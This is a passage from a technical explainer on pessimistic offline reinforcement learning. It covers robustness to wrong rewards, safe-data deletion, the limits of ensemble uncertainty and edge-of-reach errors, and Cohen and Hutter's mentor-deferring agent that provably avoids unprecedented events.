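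IQL and CQL were less robust. On the mediocre walking data, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with every reward set to zero. The wrong reward may not have caused the drop, because Li and colleagues had also removed the transitions in which the robot falls from the zero-reward runs. The algorithms treat a recorded ending as a state that lasts forever, so an agent could otherwise have stayed within the data by falling over. The true-reward runs in the table kept the falls. Removing the falls from those runs too reduced CQL's score to 2.1. The same change raised ATAC's true-reward score on the random hopping data from 5.6 to 18.8, which accounts for most of the apparent advantage of zeros over the true reward.

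People therefore still supplied some information about the task by deciding which endings counted as failures. They also set the level of pessimism for each dataset and reward type by running trained policies and comparing their true scores.

A high score with wrong rewards does not prove that pessimism produced it. The decision transformer, which is not pessimistic, scored about 108 with every wrong reward on the walking data that mix mediocre and expert behaviour, while ATAC scored between 73 and 97. But on the mediocre hopping data, the decision transformer stayed upright for only about 640 steps, far fewer than ATAC.

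Li and colleagues also tested 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Each dataset contained 10 attempts by a scripted controller and 100 by the same controller with added noise, and the trained policies faced goals that were absent from the data. On the peg-insertion task, imitation succeeded 58% of the time and ATAC 82% with the true reward. When zeros, random numbers or negated rewards replaced the true reward, ATAC succeeded 88%, 83% and 92% of the time, respectively. On the drawer-opening task, imitation succeeded 88% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 72% with the true reward and only 35% with zeros. Here too, the way attempts ended gave the agent information, because Li and colleagues marked a reached goal as permanent and cut failed attempts off at 500 steps. They note that the original benchmark lacks this mark and generally offers no such advantage.

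### Pessimism as a constraint

To explain these results, Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it were solving a constrained problem. If $\tilde r$ is the recorded reward, right or wrong, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le 0$$

where $c(s,a)$ is 1 outside the support of the data and 0 inside it. Since $c$ is never negative, only a policy that never leaves the support satisfies the constraint. Li and colleagues call the resulting tendency a *survival instinct*, though no part of the algorithm represents survival or the constraint.

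The proof uses all reward functions that equal $\tilde r$ on the support and take any values between $-R$ and 1 elsewhere. The data are consistent with all of them, and under each one a pessimistic algorithm does at most slightly worse than a policy that the data cover. One of these functions gives $-R$ everywhere outside the support. Suppose leaving the support could add at most 10 points to the reward collected inside it, and $R$ is 1,000. A policy with almost no loss under this function can then spend at most about 0.01 discounted steps outside, because with more the penalty would exceed the 10 points it could gain.

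Li and colleagues prove this property for ATAC, PSPI and a variant of MOReL, among others. For MOPO, they claim it only for a version whose penalty outside the data's support is about as large as the largest possible return. The usual MOPO penalty can be smaller where the models happen to agree. They give no such proof for IQL or CQL.

The constraint differs from imitation because it applies to the whole future. A policy can take a recorded action at every step and still reach a state with no recorded next step. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a five-by-five grid in which an agent must reach a key and avoid lava. Their dataset has 100 identical episodes that reach the key by the best route and 400 identical episodes that touch the lava. Recording stops when the agent touches the lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there until the episode ends at step 20.

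Imitation takes the most common action in each state, so it follows the 400 episodes into the lava and gets a return of −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration reaches the key and gets 0.92, the best possible return, with the true reward and with all three wrong ones. The data contain no actions from the lava state, so it gets the lowest allowed value, which also lowers the values of the states leading to it. The data do cover the whole route to the key. Under the negated reward, touching the lava gives 1 and reaching the key gives −1, but the agent still goes to the key if the lava state's value is below about −2.

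If the recordings had continued for all 20 steps after the lava, this protection would have disappeared. The data would cover both routes, and the lava route would score higher under the negated reward. Even with all rewards set to zero, the agent would head for the lava, because that route would have 400 records and its penalty would be half that of the other route, which would have 100.

### A guarantee of performance and a guarantee of safety

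The theorem that Li and colleagues prove has two parts. With $r$ as the true reward, the performance guarantee for the learned policy $\hat\pi$ is

$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \epsilon+O(\iota)$$

and the safety guarantee is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\left(\hat\pi\text{ has left the support by step }t\right)\ \le\ \iota$$

The quantity $\iota$ approaches zero as pessimism and the amount of data increase together. The number $\epsilon$ describes the data. It is the largest amount by which a policy's true return falls short of the best, among all policies that solve the constrained problem for one of the wrong rewards under consideration. When $\epsilon$ is small, the data have a *positive bias*, meaning that a policy that stays within them does well even if it pursues the wrong reward.

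The proof uses positive bias only for the performance part. The safety part requires a policy that can stay within the data's support indefinitely, and it limits the agent's departures from the data, which can be harmless or fatal. Li and colleagues turn this limit into a statement about safety by assuming that the data contain only safe states. Under that assumption, the agent visits only safe states with high probability, whatever rewards the dataset contains.

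The discount factor also weakens the guarantee over time. The chance that the agent has left the support can only grow, so the inequality limits it to at most $\iota/\gamma^t$ by step $t$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\iota=0.01$, this bound is 2.7% after 100 steps and reaches 100% after about 458. The hopping robot's episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so its survival through full episodes is a stronger result than the bound would guarantee.

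Lowering $\iota$ requires more pessimism (a larger $R$), which requires more data. In the bound Li and colleagues derive for MOReL, the error grows in proportion to $R$ and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of records, so doubling $R$ without weakening the bound requires 16 times as many records.

### Why careful data collection helps

Li and colleagues expect positive bias wherever mistakes have serious consequences, because people there tend to let only qualified operators act or to intervene before a disaster. They prove that this bias arises if operators either stop recording as soon as the reward falls well below its maximum or refuse any action after which even the best later choices would do badly. Suppose doctors have only prescribed between 8 and 12 units of a drug, and every dose in that range works nearly as well as the best. An agent confined to those doses can do little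 damage even if someone enters all the rewards with the wrong sign.

Interventions work by shortening the bad episodes in the data. If a driving instructor brakes before each collision and the recording stops there, the data contains nothing after the approach to a collision, so a pessimistic agent avoids that approach. The agent has less reason to avoid it if the recording continues through the instructor's recovery, because the data then includes what happens next.

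Skilled operators do not guarantee positive bias. Li and colleagues point out that an expert who acts with some randomness may occasionally take a very bad action, so the data can include that action. If a surgeon makes a particular error once in 1,000 operations, an imitator makes it about as often. But a pessimistic agent whose wrong reward favours the error could make it in every operation, once the data contain enough examples to shrink the uncertainty penalty.

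### Harmful data and varied data

The same mechanism preserves bad behaviour when the data contains nothing better, and the agent then needs different data. At the clinic, penalising kidney damage in the reward cannot help if every recorded treatment causes it, even if harmless treatments exist. Li and colleagues warn that offline learning can likewise preserve racial or gender bias in a dataset, and that relabelling the rewards does not easily correct it.

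More varied data can hurt an agent trained with the wrong reward, even though they help one trained with the right reward. In the table, ATAC's score with the true reward rises from 84.8 on the hopping data from one mediocre policy to 101.5 on the data from many policies, while its scores with wrong rewards fall from between 91 and 94 to between 48 and 77. The varied data contain more ways to stay within the support, and the reward determines which one the agent learns. The robot still stayed upright for over 900 steps, but the falls had been removed from the data. If the varied data had included falls that ATAC could treat as permanent states, an agent trained with a wrong reward could have learned to fall.

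This dependence on data has changed how some researchers test learned rewards. If a policy trained with false rewards also scores well, a high score is little evidence that a learned reward is good. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the three false rewards to screen datasets, treating a dataset as unsuitable if policies trained with those rewards still perform well. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports the score of an IQL policy trained with all rewards set to zero beside its other results, on the grounds that offline algorithms largely ignore rewards when all the data come from experts.

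Wrong rewards did more damage in a driving experiment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) trained agents to brake for pedestrians who step out from behind obstacles. Zero reward labels hurt IQL and CQL considerably more than a third algorithm, BPPO. The paper attributes the difference to errors that accumulate as IQL and CQL calculate each value estimate from later ones. This is weak evidence about safety on the road because the comparison concerns rewards during training, but it agrees with the finding that IQL and CQL are poor at exploiting positive bias.

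### Taking the unsafe records out

If an agent stays close to its training data, the simplest way to make it safe is to delete the unsafe records from that data. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks that assign a cost to unsafe behaviour. They deleted every transition with a cost, trained agents on the rest with two algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, and counted an agent as safe if its total cost stayed within a limit of about 34. ATAC met the limit on nine tasks and PSPI on six. The best specialised algorithm for each task, trained on all the data with the costs labelled, met it on seven.

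By that standard, deletion worked about as well as methods designed for safety, but it did not achieve what the theorem seems to guarantee. Although ATAC's training data contained no cost at all, its lowest cost on any task was 17 units, about half the limit. On the four circling tasks, its cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit. The theory does not account for the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the support of the data, and deleting records may leave no such policy. The results also come from only three training runs per task, with settings chosen by running the agents.

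Later research treats safe records as useful but insufficient. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) fits a policy to safe transitions by maximizing the probability of the recorded actions. It warns that this policy can still leave the safe data when it runs, so it uses the policy only to constrain the training of another one. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) also considers datasets with no unsafe transitions, or at most 100, but adds a written description of the safety rule. Such a description can distinguish a harmless unrecorded action from a dangerous one, which safe records alone cannot do.

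When the data mixes safe and unsafe behaviour, a policy can stay close to the data and still be unsafe. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to limit a policy's expected cost as well as its distance from the recorded behaviour. The agent must then estimate the cost of policies that nobody has run, which again requires extrapolating beyond the data. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites this difficulty as the reason policies trained this way are often either unsafe or too cautious.

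## Whether the agent can tell what it does not know

An algorithm can penalise unfamiliar actions only if it can recognise them. When a problem has few states, counting visits to each one is enough. But a walking robot's state may consist of dozens of continuous measurements that never recur exactly. Almost every count is then zero, so the algorithm has to estimate how far from the recorded points its predictions are still reliable.

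### Distance and disagreement

Geo-IQL and SUMO use the distance to the nearest records, which works only if the distance measure reflects what matters. A patient who takes one additional drug differs from the recorded patients in a single entry, yet may be in more danger than one who differs in age, weight and blood pressure.

Many model-based algorithms use an ensemble instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common formula for the disagreement among $M$ dynamics models:

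$$u(s,a)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\|f_m(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\right\|^2$$

$f_m$ is the prediction of model $m$, and $\bar f$ is the average prediction. The formula also works for several estimates of an action's value. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) defines a *deep ensemble* as a group of networks with the same architecture, data and training objective that differ only in their random starting weights.

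Penalties of this kind assume that the ensemble members disagree where data are scarce and agree where there is enough data, as *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Training pulls every member towards the same answer at the recorded points, but elsewhere each member's prediction can still depend on its starting weights.

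Safety depends on the converse, that agreement implies accuracy, and this does not follow. If $y$ is the true outcome, the members' average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\|f_m-y\right\|^2=u+\left\|\bar f-y\right\|^2$$

Disagreement is the first part, and the second is the error of the average prediction, which includes any mistake that all the members share. Suppose five models predict recovery scores of 0.69, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 for a treatment whose true score is 0.1. Their disagreement is 0.00004, but the squared error of their average is 0.36.

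Members of a deep ensemble can easily share mistakes. If recovery improves steadily as the dose rises from 8 to 12 units, networks with different starting weights may all predict that 20 units would be better still, because the data don't show that the drug becomes toxic at 15. Varying the starting weights reveals some of the uncertainty about a network's parameters, but it cannot reveal an error that every member shares because of the choice of models. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for detecting unfamiliar situations, therefore treats disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty and not as a complete measure of abnormality.

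### Early tests of ensembles

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran a large-scale comparison of existing methods for estimating classifiers' uncertainty on inputs that had shifted away from the training data. Ghasemipour and colleagues cite the comparison as evidence that deep ensembles and their variants that need less computation estimate uncertainty best, while Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, cites it as evidence that ensembles become less reliable under distribution shift. Both can be true, since the best available method may still get worse as the shift grows.

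Reinforcement learning has a difficulty that classification does not, because each value estimate becomes part of the training target for another. Many algorithms train several value networks towards the same pessimistic target. To calculate it, they average the networks' estimates of the next step's value, subtract the standard deviation, discount the result and add the reward. Ghasemipour and colleagues proved that, for very wide networks, this shared target can make the final estimates optimistic.

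The cause is how a network generalises. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5, and the networks' standard deviation is 1 at one state-action pair and 0.1 at another. The penalty at the first pair lowers a training target by 0.5. If fitting that lower target happens to raise the network's prediction at the second pair by 0.25, subtracting the second pair's own penalty of 0.1 still leaves its estimate 0.15 higher than it would have been with no pessimism.

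Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with linear models and random data. They excluded the runs in which training could diverge, and 221 of the remaining runs contained at least one pair with such a bonus. The bonus cannot arise in their algorithm, MSG, because each network learns from its own target and the algorithm subtracts the standard deviation only when it chooses actions.

The change mattered most in the "antmaze" tasks, where a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze after training on records of arbitrary walks. On the two datasets from the largest maze, MSG with 64 networks scored 73 and 71, while IQL scored 40 and 48. With four networks, MSG scored 47 and 58. Versions with shared targets, which differ by two lines of code, failed completely. Ensembles that need less computation because their members share most of one network failed with most settings.

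Even in MSG, disagreement within the ensemble was not always enough. When the data came only from experts, Ghasemipour and colleagues sometimes had to add a CQL-style term that lowers the values of actions missing from the data. They suggest that networks trained without any poor actions cannot predict how poor such actions are. An ensemble may therefore give little warning when trained on data from skilled operators, although such data can keep a pessimistic agent safe even when its rewards are wrong.

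### Does disagreement track real errors?

A penalty should be larger where errors are larger, and it should be large enough. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) separates these two properties in a test of RWM-U, a published dynamics model for a four-legged robot. RWM-U uses the disagreement among its five members as a penalty. On 20 recorded stretches of walking, disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for forecasts of up to 100 steps, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

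The disagreement greatly understated the size of the errors. If it were the standard deviation of normally distributed errors, 68% of the errors would fall within it, but only 4.6% did in 100-step forecasts. Reaching 68% required multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 for a single step and by 31 for 100 steps. A designer could correct a constant factor by raising the penalty's weight, but this factor grows with the length of the forecast, so no single weight corrects it.

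One of the two causes Singh found is that the members share 89% of their parameters, so they can disagree only about what the remaining parts compute. Training five separate networks instead roughly halved the ratio of error to disagreement over 100 steps.

The other cause is that RWM-U feeds the average prediction back to every member after each step. Suppose one member predicts that the robot drifts one centimetre left per step, and another predicts one centimetre right. If each continues from its own predictions, their predictions are two metres apart after 100 steps. If both restart from the average at each step, their predictions are never more than two centimetres apart. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) likewise distinguishes drawing a new model at each step from keeping one model for a whole simulated episode, which preserves the link between its successive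 predictions. When Singh let each member of RWM-U continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%.

This shortfall undermines the theory despite the high rank correlation. Jin and colleagues proved their guarantee for pessimistic value iteration on the condition that the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error at every state-action pair, and ranking the errors correctly does not ensure that. Singh trained no policy, so how much harm the shortfall does in practice is unknown. But his data came from one robot walking on flat ground, so disagreement was too small even before the robot met anything unusual.

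Vakalis tested a larger shift, using five models that predict what a camera will show as a simulated robot runs. She measured how well the models' disagreement ranked their errors. The rank correlation was 0.68 when the robot's actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.03, indistinguishable from no relation, when the actions were random. The disagreement was therefore informative only near the training data, and a pessimistic agent most needs it elsewhere.

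Distance to the data did not solve the problem. In two other families of models, Vakalis compared three ways of ranking errors across a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar situations:

| Model family | Disagreement | Distance to the data | Both, equally weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.39 |

The combined score improved the ranking slightly in the first family, but here it was a little worse than disagreement alone. An estimator that works for one kind of model therefore needs to be tested again before anyone relies on it for another. The high figure for TD-MPC2 shows that disagreement can work even away from the data.

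Disagreement can also fail to reveal errors when a model simulates many steps. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the image-based models behind Dreamer, a widely used algorithm that trains its policy on imagined experience. In 50-step simulations started from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the error in the robot's predicted body position kept growing. The imagined robot had drifted back into familiar situations, but the robot in the real simulator, given the same actions, had not. The models also systematically overestimated rewards.

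A penalty based on this disagreement would apply to the first few steps of an imaginary recovery, and the rest would be treated as well understood. In a comparison model that worked directly with joint positions and velocities, predictions from unfamiliar states instead became visibly unstable, which is easier to detect. Berger and colleagues chose their unfamiliar starting states by looking for high disagreement, so they could not have found unfamiliar states on which the ensemble agreed from the start.

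### Perfect dynamics and the edge of reach

If penalties work by guarding against errors in the learned dynamics, an agent with perfect dynamics should need none. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and changing nothing else in training. The penalties in MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all became zero, because the simulator was deterministic and left no disagreement between predictions to penalize. This made the three algorithms identical, and the resulting procedure failed on most of the datasets. On five of the nine, its score fell from between 88 and 115 to below 20.

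The failure occurs because the simulations are short. These algorithms start each simulation from a recorded state and stop after a few steps, often one to five, to keep model errors from accumulating. As a result, some states can appear only at the end of a simulation, whatever the agent does. Sims and colleagues call these *edge-of-reach* states. The value of such a state is used to compute the target for the step before it, but the agent never acts from that state, so training never corrects the value.

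An error in the value of an edge state spreads backwards with little loss. If the value at the end of a five-step simulation is 100 too high and the discount factor is 0.99, the error adds about 96 to the estimate four steps earlier. The policy then learns to head for whichever edge state has the most inflated value. Because one network supplies all the values, raising the earlier estimates can raise the edge state's value further.

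On the walking data, the estimated values rose above $10^{10}$. Rewards in the learned model averaged about 4 per step, almost the same as in the true environment, and even 4 per step forever would add up to only 400 after discounting. Exaggerated rewards therefore cannot explain the values.

To isolate the cause, Sims and colleagues built a small problem in which an agent moves around a plane. Simulations lasted 10 steps, while real episodes lasted 30. The agent improved at first, then started aiming for states it had not tried. Eventually it ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary state at the edge of reach. The agent learned the task when the researchers inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states sampled.

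Their practical remedy, RAVL, moves the pessimism from the dynamics to the values. It trains an ensemble of value networks, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates in each target. The networks tend to disagree about edge states, because none of them has trained there, so the minimum keeps those values down. The averages over three datasets per robot are:

| Robot | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
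|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopping | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walking | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

With learned dynamics, RAVL does about as well as MOBILE, without any penalty on the dynamics. Sims and colleagues conclude that the older penalties helped mainly by accident, because model uncertainty is higher and edge-of-reach states are more common far from the data. The evidence for this overlap is moderate, with correlations of 0.27, 0.43 and 0.49 between MOPO's penalty and the variance of RAVL's value networks on three datasets.

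Given this result, high benchmark scores are weaker evidence for uncertainty penalties, because a penalty can raise the score without measuring the errors it is supposed to measure. The result also means improving an agent's model can make the agent worse if its caution depended on the model being poor.

One weakness of RAVL is that it trains all its value networks on one shared minimum, a design that failed in Ghasemipour and colleagues' maze tasks. Sims and colleagues tested RAVL on locomotion tasks, where that design had caused less trouble. They note that the learned dynamics in these benchmarks are unusually accurate. Where learned dynamics are less accurate, an agent may need both kinds of pessimism.

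Ni and colleagues propose a different remedy, simulating for longer. Discounting reduces the weight of the uncorrected final value to 95% after five steps and to less than 1% after 500. Their penalty-free algorithm, NEUBAY, commonly simulates between 64 and 512 steps. It still depends on disagreement, because it ends a simulation when disagreement exceeds a threshold. A confident error in the dynamics would therefore not end the simulation.

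### Searching for confident mistakes

The agent on the plane found a tiny fraction of uncorrected states because its training rewarded it for finding them. With an uncertainty penalty, the agent still searches for overestimated actions, but it now favours actions that look both good and certain. These include actions about which every member of the ensemble makes the same mistake.

Suppose the clinic's agent can choose the usual treatment or any of 1,000 untested drug combinations. The usual treatment has a true score of 0.6 and a worst-case score of 0.55, and each combination has a true score of 0.2. For 999 of the combinations, at least one of the agent's five models predicts a score below 0.5. For the remaining one, all five predict between 0.84 and 0.90. The agent compares the worst-case scores, 0.84 and 0.55, and prescribes that combination to everyone. Using its ensemble, the agent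 correctly rejected 99.9% of the bad options, but it still does as badly as if it had picked a combination at random.

How often this happens depends on how much the models' errors have in common. Suppose each model's error on each combination is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. If all the errors are independent, the chance that five models all put a given combination above 0.55 is about 1 in 37,500. The chance that they do this for at least one of the 1,000 combinations is then 2.6%.

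If half the variance of each error is common to all five models, about 9 combinations in 1,000 get through, and the agent is almost certain to choose one of them. With 64 models and the same shared error, the chance that any combination gets through falls to about 10%, but an agent that can search 100,000 combinations is again almost certain to find one.

Rank correlations give little information about this risk, because they summarise all the cases in a test while the search selects the most extreme one. Singh's test used recorded actions, and Vakalis's used actions from a trained policy or random ones. Neither test used actions that a planner had selected from thousands because the same ensemble rated them good and certain. Testing those actions means carrying them out, which is acceptable in a simulator but is what the clinic hopes to avoid.

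Limiting the search gives partial protection without a better estimator. With five models and half-shared errors, an agent that considered only 10 of the combinations would have about an 8% chance of making a confident mistake. BCQ goes further by drawing its few candidates from a model of what people did, which excludes most dangerous combinations before the agent compares them.

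## A proof that a pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented events

The networks in an ensemble can all make the same mistake, because their training doesn't ensure that at least one of them predicts the disaster. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent whose uncertainty set has this kind of assurance. They proved that a pessimistic enough version of the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even one its designers never imagined.

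Designers can't list every bad outcome in a complex environment, so they can't prevent them all by forbidding each one. In a small problem, they might instead permit only actions that a trusted person has already taken in the same state. That rule is of little use when states rarely recur, and in a changing environment an action that was safe last year may be dangerous now.

### Planning and deferring

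The agent has a single lifetime with no resets. It begins with a countable collection of models, which may be infinite, and gives each model $\nu$ a positive prior probability $w(\nu)$. A model predicts the next observation and reward from the agent's entire history, so it can represent environments that change. After each step, the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the probability that its model gave to what happened and then rescaling them all to add up to 1.

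To form its uncertainty set, the agent adds models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Suppose five models have probabilities 0.6, 0.25, 0.1, 0.04 and 0.01. With $\beta=0.9$ the set contains the first three, and with $\beta=0.97$ it contains the first four. The agent then finds the maximin policy over this set, so a higher $\beta$ makes it more pessimistic. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Cohen and Hutter scale the expected return to the same range.

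Such an agent would explore very little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy that can make decisions for it. The agent also keeps probabilities over models of how the mentor behaves, which it updates whenever the mentor acts. At each step it draws one model of the environment and one of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates the return $X$ that this mentor would get in this environment. It compares $X$ with $Y$, the worst-case return of its own best policy, and defers to the mentor if $X$ exceeds $Y$ by more than a random positive amount. If that amount is uniform between 0 and 2, one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the agent defers 15% of the time when $X$ exceeds $Y$ by 0.3, and 0.5% of the time when the gap is 0.01.

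A second rule, which matters more for safety, is that the agent always defers to its mentor if $Y=0$, meaning that every policy has a worst-case return of zero. When the clinic's agent faces a new disease, it has no familiar treatment to fall back on, but if it has a mentor, it can let the doctor decide.

### The theorem

An *event* $E$ is a set of histories, each ending in an action, and $E$ happens when the agent's history, including the action just taken, belongs to that set. The main theorem states that

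$$\Pr\left(\text{the agent itself ever causes } E \text{ for the first time}\right)\ \le\ \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the true environment, $w(\mu)$ is its prior probability, and $c_E$ is the prior probability of a certain pessimistic variant of $\mu$ divided by $w(\mu)$. The bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, however long, but excludes occasions when the mentor selects the action.

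The theorem also requires a test for $E$ that is not too hard to compute. Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent considers every model that a program can run within some limit on time and memory. To check whether $E$ has just happened, a program must need no more than the same memory limit and, at step $t$, the time limit divided by $t$, which leaves time to repeat the check at every step. If the agent considers all models that run in polynomial time, it can avoid any event that a program can detect in polynomial time, since a polynomial divided by $t$ still grows polynomially.

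Designers don't have to write this test, or even know what $E$ is. In a forum post, Cohen (writing as michaelcohen, 2020) gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead." This qualifies as an event because of the word "probably": the agent's history can determine whether an outcome is probable even when it can't determine whether it will occur.

### The twin model

The proof uses a twin $\mu_E$ of the true environment $\mu$. The twin makes the same predictions as $\mu$ until $E$ happens, and from then on it predicts a reward of zero at every step. A program for the twin runs the program for $\mu$, checks for $E$ at each step and sets the reward to zero once $E$ has happened. The limits on the test for $E$ ensure that this longer program is still in the agent's collection. The twin therefore has a positive prior, and $c_E=w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$.

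Until $E$ happens, the true environment $\mu$ and its twin $\mu_E$ assign the same probability to every observation and reward. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their weights by the same factor at every step, so the twin's weight stays exactly $c_E$ times the weight of $\mu$, and only evidence from $E$ itself can change this ratio.

The clinic example shows why this is useful. A successful trial led the agent to give the new treatment even to patients on a drug that made it lethal. Let $E$ be the event that a patient on that drug gets the new treatment. None of the trial's patients took the drug, so the twin predicts the trial's results as well as the truth does. It also predicts zero reward forever after $E$ first happens. It is medically absurd that one prescription would end all reward for every later patient, but the twin only has to fit the data and have enough prior probability to enter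 the uncertainty set.

Whether it carries enough weight depends on the weight of the true model, which can fall by bad luck. If a fair coin comes up heads ten times in a row, for example, a model of a coin biased towards heads gains weight and the true model loses it. Cohen and Hutter bound the chance of a large fall with a standard result, Doob's martingale inequality. The reciprocal of the true model's weight, $1/w(\mu\mid h)$ for a history $h$, behaves like the price of a share in a fair market, because its expected value after the next step equals its value now. The chance that such a price ever rises to $k$ times its starting value is at most $1/k$. Otherwise someone could make money on average from a fair bet by buying a share and selling it after that rise. If the true model starts with weight 0.01, the chance that its weight ever falls to 0.0001 is therefore at most 1%, whatever the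 agent does.

Suppose the truth's probability stays above that level, so that the twin's stays above $0.0001\,c_E$. The models outside the uncertainty set have a combined probability below $1-\beta$. If $1-\beta$ is no larger than $0.0001\,c_E$, the twin is too probable to be one of them, so it must be in the set at every step until $E$ happens.

Any policy that would cause $E$ with its next action then has a worst-case return of zero. The maximin agent prefers any policy with a positive worst-case return, and if there is none, it defers to the mentor. In either case, it does not cause $E$ itself. The same argument with a general threshold in place of 0.0001 gives the bound in the theorem.

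Zero is also the lowest return that any model can predict. When its set of models was too wide, the pessimistic agent in the clinic abandoned its usual treatment for an unfamiliar one with a slightly better worst case. An action that would cause an event with a twin in the set cannot be chosen this way, because its worst case is zero and so is never better than that of another action. If every action has a worst case of zero, the mentor decides.

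### How pessimistic the agent must be

The denominator of the bound, $c_E\,w(\mu)$, is the twin's prior probability. If $w(\mu)=0.01$ and $c_E=2^{-20}$ (about one in a million), that prior is about $9.5\times10^{-9}$. Holding the chance of $E$ to 1% then requires $1-\beta$ of about $10^{-10}$, so the agent has to consider models until they cover 99.99999999% of its belief.

If the prior halves for each additional bit of program and the check for $E$ adds 20 bits, the ratio is $2^{-20}$. Twenty bits is less than three letters of ordinary text. If the check added 1,000 bits, about as much as a short sentence, the same 1% bound would require $1-\beta$ of about $10^{-305}$. The check would add fewer bits if the program for a rich environment already computed much of what the check needs, as it may, but nobody has calculated $c_E$ for a realistic catastrophe.

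Cohen and Hutter partly address this difficulty by suggesting that the mentor act for the first $N$ steps and that the agent's beliefs at that point become its new prior. This could make $w(\mu)$ quite large in practice. In the example, raising $w(\mu)$ from 0.01 to nearly 1 would relax the requirement on $\beta$ by a factor of up to 100. However, demonstrations cannot improve $c_E$, the more serious of the two factors, because the ratio of twin to truth never changes unless the mentor causes $E$.

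The proof covers many events at once, which is not obvious from the theorem's statement. If the probability the agent assigns to the truth never falls too far, the agent is protected against every event whose ratio is at least as large as the one the designers allowed for. Because the same condition covers all these events, their chances of failure do not add up, even for a thousand of them. Designers can therefore choose $\beta$ by deciding how complicated an event they want to guard against, without listing events.

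The same breadth makes the agent avoid harmless novelties. Let $E$ be the arrival of step 1,024, which is simple to detect. If the set includes its twin, which predicts zero reward at that step, every action there has a worst case of zero, and the agent must ask the mentor to act merely because of the step number. Cohen and Hutter therefore assume that true rewards never fall below some positive amount, so the reward at step 1,024 rules out the twin. Under that assumption, they prove that the zero-value rule forces the agent to defer only finitely many times. Cohen's post adds that if people failed to keep rewards above zero, the performance results would fail but the safety results would still hold.

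### Matching the mentor

An agent that always deferred to the mentor would trivially satisfy the safety theorem, so Cohen and Hutter also prove that their agent learns to act without deferring. With probability 1, the probability of deferring approaches zero, and the expected return of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, up to an arbitrarily small shortfall.

The argument begins with the fact that, in Bayesian learning, if the truth has a positive prior, every other model either comes to predict the same future as the truth or loses all its probability. The models in the uncertainty set therefore eventually predict the consequences of the agent's actual behaviour correctly. A twin can keep some probability because its predictions differ from the truth only for an event that never happens.

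Suppose the mentor could forever do better than the agent by some fixed margin. The agent would keep seeing a possible gain from deferring, so its probability of deferring would not shrink to zero. It would watch the mentor for longer and longer stretches and learn how much reward the mentor's policy gets, and its worst-case estimate for that policy would approach the true value. A maximin agent would by then have adopted a policy at least as good. Any remaining advantage for the mentor would have to come from ever more distant rewards, whose value discounting shrinks toward zero, so the fixed margin could not last.

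The performance result compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's present situation onward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) classes it among guarantees that ignore the agent's earlier errors. An agent that had burned down the clinic would still match the mentor if it did as well as the mentor could in the ruins, so the result provides no protection on its own. Cohen and Hutter note that traps of this kind make it impossible to bound the total loss in general environments. Other schemes for asking for help do bound the total loss, but they need extra assumptions. Plaut and colleagues assume that knowledge carries over between similar states.

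### Actions the mentor would never take

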